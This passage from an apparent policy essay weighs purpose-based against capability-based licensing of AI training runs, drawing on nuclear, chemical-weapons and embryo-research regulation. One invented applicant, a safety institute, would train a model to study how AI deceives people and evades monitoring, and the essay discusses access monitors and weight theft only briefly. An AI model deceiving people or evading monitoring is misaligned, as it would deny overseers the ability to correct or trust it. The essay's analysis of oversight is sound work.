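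Canada ended all nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor, the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned. The Soviet Union supplied fuel and equipment instead, and India ran the reactor until 2010.

The countries that exported nuclear technology then tightened their rules. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978 (Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*). The guidelines require a buyer to explicitly rule out any nuclear explosive device, so it can no longer argue that an explosion is peaceful. Canada also wanted suppliers to insist on "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the imported equipment. France objected, and the group worked by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major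 Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Members made full-scope safeguards a general condition of new supply only in 1992 and 1993 (NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains that a buyer who passes equipment to a third country must also impose the same conditions, and may need the original supplier's approval. But the guidelines are voluntary, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

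### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI is the best-known AI developer with a social purpose in its founding documents. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and stated in its certificate of incorporation that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology" when applicable. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

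In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its non-profit's control of the business. American charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce this. After talks with the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, the company announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of it.

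The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for several commitments. The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

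These conditions are much more specific than OpenAI's mission. An official can check who appointed a director or whether the committee had the power to stop a release, but would struggle to show that a product fails to benefit humanity. The conditions also leave OpenAI free to choose its products. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after Altman called advertising a last resort. OpenAI can reasonably argue that advertising serves the mission because it helps pay for free access.

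Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival AI business, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI kept to its mission, but it suggests that legislators shouldn't count on donors or competitors to hold a developer to its stated purpose.

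The attorneys general did better because OpenAI needed their cooperation at the time. A licensing authority would have similar leverage whenever a developer applied to license its next training run. Between applications, it would need conditions it could enforce on models that already exist.

### Inspection and fresh approval

Inspectors can check how people use a finished model more easily than they can work out the purpose of a training run. They can buy the product, read the customer contracts and examine a sample of conversations. If 2 per cent of conversations are for a prohibited purpose, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors would still have to decide what counts as a prohibited purpose. For example, a patient may ask a medical assistant where to buy shoes, and a hospital may use the same assistant to write a fundraising letter.

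The authority could also require fresh approval before a change of use. Planning law in England does this, with results similar to the FCC's. Owners generally need permission to move a building from one class of use to another. Since 2020, however, a single class has covered shops, offices, restaurants, gyms and clinics, so an owner can usually switch among them without applying. Broad classes reduce work for owners and officials, but they also make the original purpose matter less.

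Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. For example, a retailer would take on these duties if it turned its shopping assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. The original provider must normally help by supplying information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

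Article 25 puts the duty on the company that makes the change, which is sensible because the original developer may not know about it. The company takes on new duties but does not generally need official permission first. The article also applies only when the new use is riskier. A switch from medicine to shopping would not trigger it, even though it would remove the reason for a licence granted for medical benefit. A purpose-based law would therefore need a wider rule that also covered safe but less valuable uses, and the authority would have many more applications to judge.

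The European Commission uses a different test, set out in its 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the full example run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $28 million of computing. The $1 million conversion to a shopping assistant would be far below this threshold, and many changes of use need only new written instructions.

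### Sales and published weights

A developer that sells a copy of its model's parameters, or weights, enables the buyer to change how the model is used. Under a rule like the one on nuclear resale, the developer would need the authority's consent to transfer the weights, and the buyer would have to accept the same conditions and seek consent before transferring the weights again. The rule should also apply when the whole company is sold or goes bankrupt, since creditors in a bankruptcy will want the highest price for the model. A customer could still use the model's answers to train its own model, so the developer would have to watch for that as well.

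Limits on a model's purpose are hard to enforce once its developer publishes the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to China's army, had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the researchers' copy. Within days, Meta itself relaxed the prohibition, announcing that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

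An authority that grants a licence based on stated purpose should forbid publication of the weights unless it would accept any use of the model. This restriction would hurt universities and small companies, which rely on published models.

### Revocation

Revocation works best while the developer runs the model on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable. If a developer broke its purpose condition, an authority could order it to withdraw the model, but hospitals that depend on the service might lose it because the developer had also sold it to a retailer. The authority would usually do better to stop the unauthorised use first and revoke the permission entirely only if the developer refused.

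Developers also need a fair procedure. In one case, the FCC considered revoking low-power television licences and asked an administrative law judge to decide whether the people involved had the character to hold them. A similar hearing over an AI model could take months, so the authority would need power to suspend the disputed use in the meantime.

After revocation, the developer would still have the weights. The law could require it to delete them or place them with a custodian. Deletion has a precedent in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs, after accusing it of misleading those users about face recognition. Deletion also reduces the incentive to break the rules, because the company loses what it built. But inspectors would have to find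 every copy, and the developer might already have used the model to train its successor.

### Purpose checks on access

Purpose is a more useful test when a developer decides who may use a finished model. The developer can see what each customer asks for, compare it with the stated purpose and close the account the same day. It can also give one customer an ability and refuse it to another, which is not possible through a training licence.

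In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some restrictions for people who defend computer systems. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need more capable or less restricted models have to apply separately. Automated monitors still look for signs of misuse, and the rules forbid stealing data, spreading malware and testing systems without authorisation. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for users who went through further checks.

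Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program the same month, for professionals who look for software flaws or test their clients' defences. Its Project Glasswing had begun with chosen organisations that already maintained important software. Selecting organisations by their existing work is a strong check on purpose, because an applicant can't easily invent years of public work on a web browser. But it leaves out capable defenders who have no well-known employer.

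An identity check can confirm who an applicant is, but not what they will do. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, with hacking for the Chinese government. Such a company could look like a genuine defender on paper. Criminals can also steal an approved user's account. Developers can reduce these risks by asking for proof about the particular job. For example, they could require a tester who wants to attack a website to first place a code on it, which only someone who controls the site can do.

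Developers can only monitor work they can see. A bank may not want an AI company to keep records of the bank's security flaws, and OpenAI has warned that customers who want no records kept may face limits on its more permissive models. Developers also choose who qualifies, and may be slow to approve a competitor or a critic. A public authority could set common standards for these checks and hear appeals from rejected applicants, without judging every applicant itself.

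## Combining purpose and capability in one licence

A law can take account of purpose without relying on it alone. Regulators of chemical weapons, nuclear material and British embryo research consider what an activity is for, but also measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. These regimes have run for decades, so there is a record of what each one caught and missed.

### Grams of nerve agent

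Makers of ballpoint pens use thiodiglycol in their ink, and a weapons programme can turn the same chemical into mustard gas. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997, counts a toxic chemical or its ingredients as a weapon unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. If a pen maker needs 5 tonnes a year and orders 100, the extra 95 are evidence against its stated purpose, much as Japan's catch targets were in the whaling case.

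The treaty has fixed limits for the chemicals on its Schedule 1, such as sarin and VX, which have few peaceful uses:

| Who makes or holds Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Treaty oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory, for research or medicine | Under 100 grams a year | None |
| A larger facility, for research or medicine | 10 kg a year | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
| One facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | The same |
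| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, 500 litres in total | The same |
| A whole country, for all permitted purposes | 1 tonne at any time | Yearly declarations |

Purpose affects which limit applies. A laboratory can make 90 grams of a nerve agent for medical research without declaring it under the treaty, but it can't use that exemption to test gas masks, because that is protective work. A country can't have more than a tonne for any purpose.

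One exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on both purpose and quantity. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on the convention's Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts for diagnostic tests. Governments normally have to give 30 days' notice before they send a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Since 1999 they have been able to give notice on the day for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, if it is for medical or diagnostic use.

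Inspectors have a good record with the stocks that governments declare, but a poor one with those they hide. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed. Inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's enforcement body, suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they found the missing weapons only in 2026, more than a year after the Assad government fell. They worked with the country's new authorities (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). The cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile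 purge*, 2026).

The list also had a gap. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on Schedule 1. Member countries voted in 2019 to add such agents, and OPCW (2020) set out what governments would have to declare as a result. The attack was illegal anyway, because any toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. An AI law could copy this by banning anyone from training a model to help make weapons, however small the run, which would cover some of the cases that the threshold missed.

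### Kilograms of uranium

Most countries have promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. People can disagree about what such a promise means, as they did over India's use of the CIRUS reactor, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also measures the material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2022). OpenAI used a similar standard when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level.

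James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the values. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 if it makes up less than 20 per cent of the uranium, and 25 kg if it makes up 20 per cent or more. Dividing by the percentage gives the total weight of uranium:

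| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-235 in one significant quantity | Total uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, typical of power stations | 75 kg | 1,500 kg |
| 19.75 per cent | 75 kg | 380 kg |
| 20 per cent | 25 kg | 125 kg |
| 90 per cent, typical of weapons | 25 kg | 28 kg |

The 20 per cent line in uranium enrichment is a convention. Uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent differs little from uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and at either level an enrichment plant has already done about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Designers of several new reactors have chosen fuel just below the line, and AI developers would probably plan training runs just below a compute threshold in the same way.

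The one-tonne limit on nerve agents is a maximum, but a country may hold many times a significant quantity of nuclear material if inspectors can account for it. Inspectors use the significant quantities to decide how closely to look. They aim to detect a missing significant quantity within a month if the material is fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

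Measurement has exposed false statements. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran said its programme was peaceful, but it had no power station that needed such fuel, and other governments could judge the claim against the inspectors' estimate.

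The worst failure was in Iraq, where inspectors checked declared material through the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site. They learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, and many countries have since accepted them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions still cover only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

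### Fourteen days for an embryo

British law combines the two tests most tightly. Research on human embryos requires a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the research must relate to one of eight main purposes, which include treating serious disease, understanding miscarriage and improving contraception. The HFEA must also be satisfied that the project needs embryos, and researchers who want to create embryos, instead of using those left over from fertility treatment, must show an exceptional need. A research licence lasts at most three years.

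Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence, whatever its purpose, can authorise keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks the start of the body's layout. The law treats the streak as appearing by day 14 at the latest, so research must stop by then. The philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed the limit in 1984, wanted a rule that was easy to check. "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

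The law has worked well so far, although it was easy to obey at first. Researchers depend on fertility clinics for embryos, and the HFEA already licenses the clinics. Licence holders also report each year how many embryos they created, used and disposed of. Breaking the limit can mean ten years in prison. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent ethics body, found no study that had grown a human embryo past 14 days. It also reports that the most successful attempts reached only 12 or 13 days, so for most of the rule's life nobody could have broken it.

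Scientists can now get close to the 14-day limit on human embryo research, and pressure to extend it is growing. The HFEA proposed allowing up to 28 days, case by case, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In July 2025 the government had "no current plans" to change the limit (Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025)), and in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. On 8 December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a new maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a limit for their own project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

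In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. It restricted almost nothing until scientists could reach the limit, and then they asked for an extension. She also notes that the scientists who promise medical benefits stand to gain from the change. AI legislators should expect the same. A capability ceiling well above today's models would be easy to pass, but companies would start lobbying to raise it as they approached it. An early ceiling would still have some use, because companies would at least have to make their case in public before crossing it.

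The Act also has no specific rules for structures grown from stem cells, which can now resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. Ministers can widen the legal definition of an embryo by regulation. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks it would be wrong to regulate these structures as embryos, and warns that a similar interpretation effectively halted the research in Australia. A compute threshold leaves much the same gap for distilled models.

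### A design for AI

The three regimes suggest a licence with a lower and an upper limit on dangerous ability. Below the lower limit, the authority would not need to consider purpose, just as the chemical treaty leaves small medical laboratories alone. Above the upper limit, nobody would get a licence, however good the purpose. Between the limits, the developer would have to show that its purpose required a model that capable. The authority could also set a limit for each project, as Nuffield proposes for embryos, so that a company with a modest aim could not train up to the legal maximum.

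The comparison with nuclear material breaks down once a model exists. Inspectors at a nuclear plant check its books with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inventory accounting can reveal the theft of plutonium or AI chips, which a thief has to carry away, but a model can be stolen by copying it, so it needs continuous protection. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg, ships 40 kg and has 88 kg at the end, then 2 kg is unaccounted for, a quarter of a significant quantity. If somebody copies a model, the developer still has the original, and an inventory would show nothing missing. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

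Nobody has agreed on a unit of danger for AI either. Experts argue about whether 8 kg is the right figure for plutonium, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, but a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1945. The FLOP needed for a given AI ability keep falling. Test scores measure danger more directly, but they also go out of date as developers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities and defenders repair the flaws it could exploit. The limits in an AI law would therefore have to change far more often than those in the nuclear and embryo regimes have.

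### Three applicants

The applicants, scores and limits in this example are invented. A company wants to train a general-purpose model "to cure disease", using the full example run. A university laboratory wants to train a protein model for designing vaccines and plans to publish its parameters. A safety institute wants to train a frontier-scale model only to study how such models deceive people and evade monitoring.

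All three have to apply for a licence because the law covers training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP if the model learns from biological sequences. The authority forecasts each model's score out of 100 on a test of its most worrying skill. The chances below assume that forecast errors are normally distributed.

| | Disease company | Vaccine laboratory | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
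| Training computation | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Approximate cost | $83 million | $1.4 million | $139 million |
| Skill tested | Hacking | Designing viruses | Hacking |
| Forecast score | 58 | 38 | 74 |
| Median error of such forecasts | 4.3 points | 10 points | 4.3 points |
| Chance of passing 50 | 90% | 21% | Over 99% |
| Chance of passing 80 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 17% |
| Security | High | Ordinary | High |

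The purpose-only authority grants a licence if the main aim of the training is to treat disease or make AI safer and the plan is reasonable for that aim. It has no rules about the model's capability.

The capability-only authority requires high security if the chance of passing 50 is above 15 per cent. High security means well-guarded computers, no publication of the parameters and safeguards against dangerous requests. The authority refuses everyone whose chance of passing 80 is above 15 per cent.

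The combined authority uses the same limits, but applicants whose models are likely to need high security must also show that their purpose requires such a model. If they can show this but can't afford the security, they may train and run the model on guarded public computers.

| Applicant | Purpose only | Capability only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease company | Grants. Likely error: a capable hacking model with no required safeguards | Grants, with high security. Likely error: the safeguards fail | Refuses. Likely error: patients lose a useful model |
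| Vaccine laboratory | Grants, and allows publication. Likely error: somebody retrains the model to design viruses | Refuses, because the laboratory lacks high security. Likely error: a harmless vaccine project stops | Grants, on public computers and without publication. Likely error: an insider copies the model |
| Safety institute | Grants. Likely error: the model is too dangerous for anyone to hold | Refuses. Likely error: the model would have stayed below 80 | Refuses. Likely error: the same |

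The purpose-only authority approves all three applicants because they state good purposes and may well be telling the truth. It never considers that the institute's model would be the most dangerous.

For the disease company, the combined design probably leads to a worse decision than licensing by capability alone. Officials refuse the licence because curing disease doesn't seem to require a score of 58 in hacking. But medical researchers need a model that programs well, and after Mythos Preview, officials would be guessing whether the company could build one that isn't also good at hacking. If the company's security is good enough for a score of 58, a licence with strict conditions makes more sense than a refusal.

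Purpose is more useful in the laboratory's case. Its model's forecast score is well below 50, and the laboratory has difficulty mainly because forecasts for biological models are so uncertain. The authority can't offer guarded computers to everyone, and vaccine design is a good reason to give this laboratory high priority. A mistake about its purpose would also matter less, because the public computers limit what the laboratory can do with the model.

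Refusing the institute a licence will seem perverse, since its work might make other models safer. British law is just as strict with embryo research, where even a scientist who studies miscarriage has to stop at 14 days. If the authority made an exception for safety research, many developers would claim to be doing it. A staged licence would help by letting the institute do the first tenth of the run, for about $14 million, and then get a better forecast. If the forecast stayed at 74 but its median error fell to 3 points, the chance of passing 80 would drop to about 9 per cent, and the run could continue.

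These results depend on the 15 per cent tolerance. If the legislature chose 25 per cent instead, and the evidence about purposes and models stayed the same, the laboratory could publish its model and the institute would get its licence at once, under both the capability-only and the combined design.
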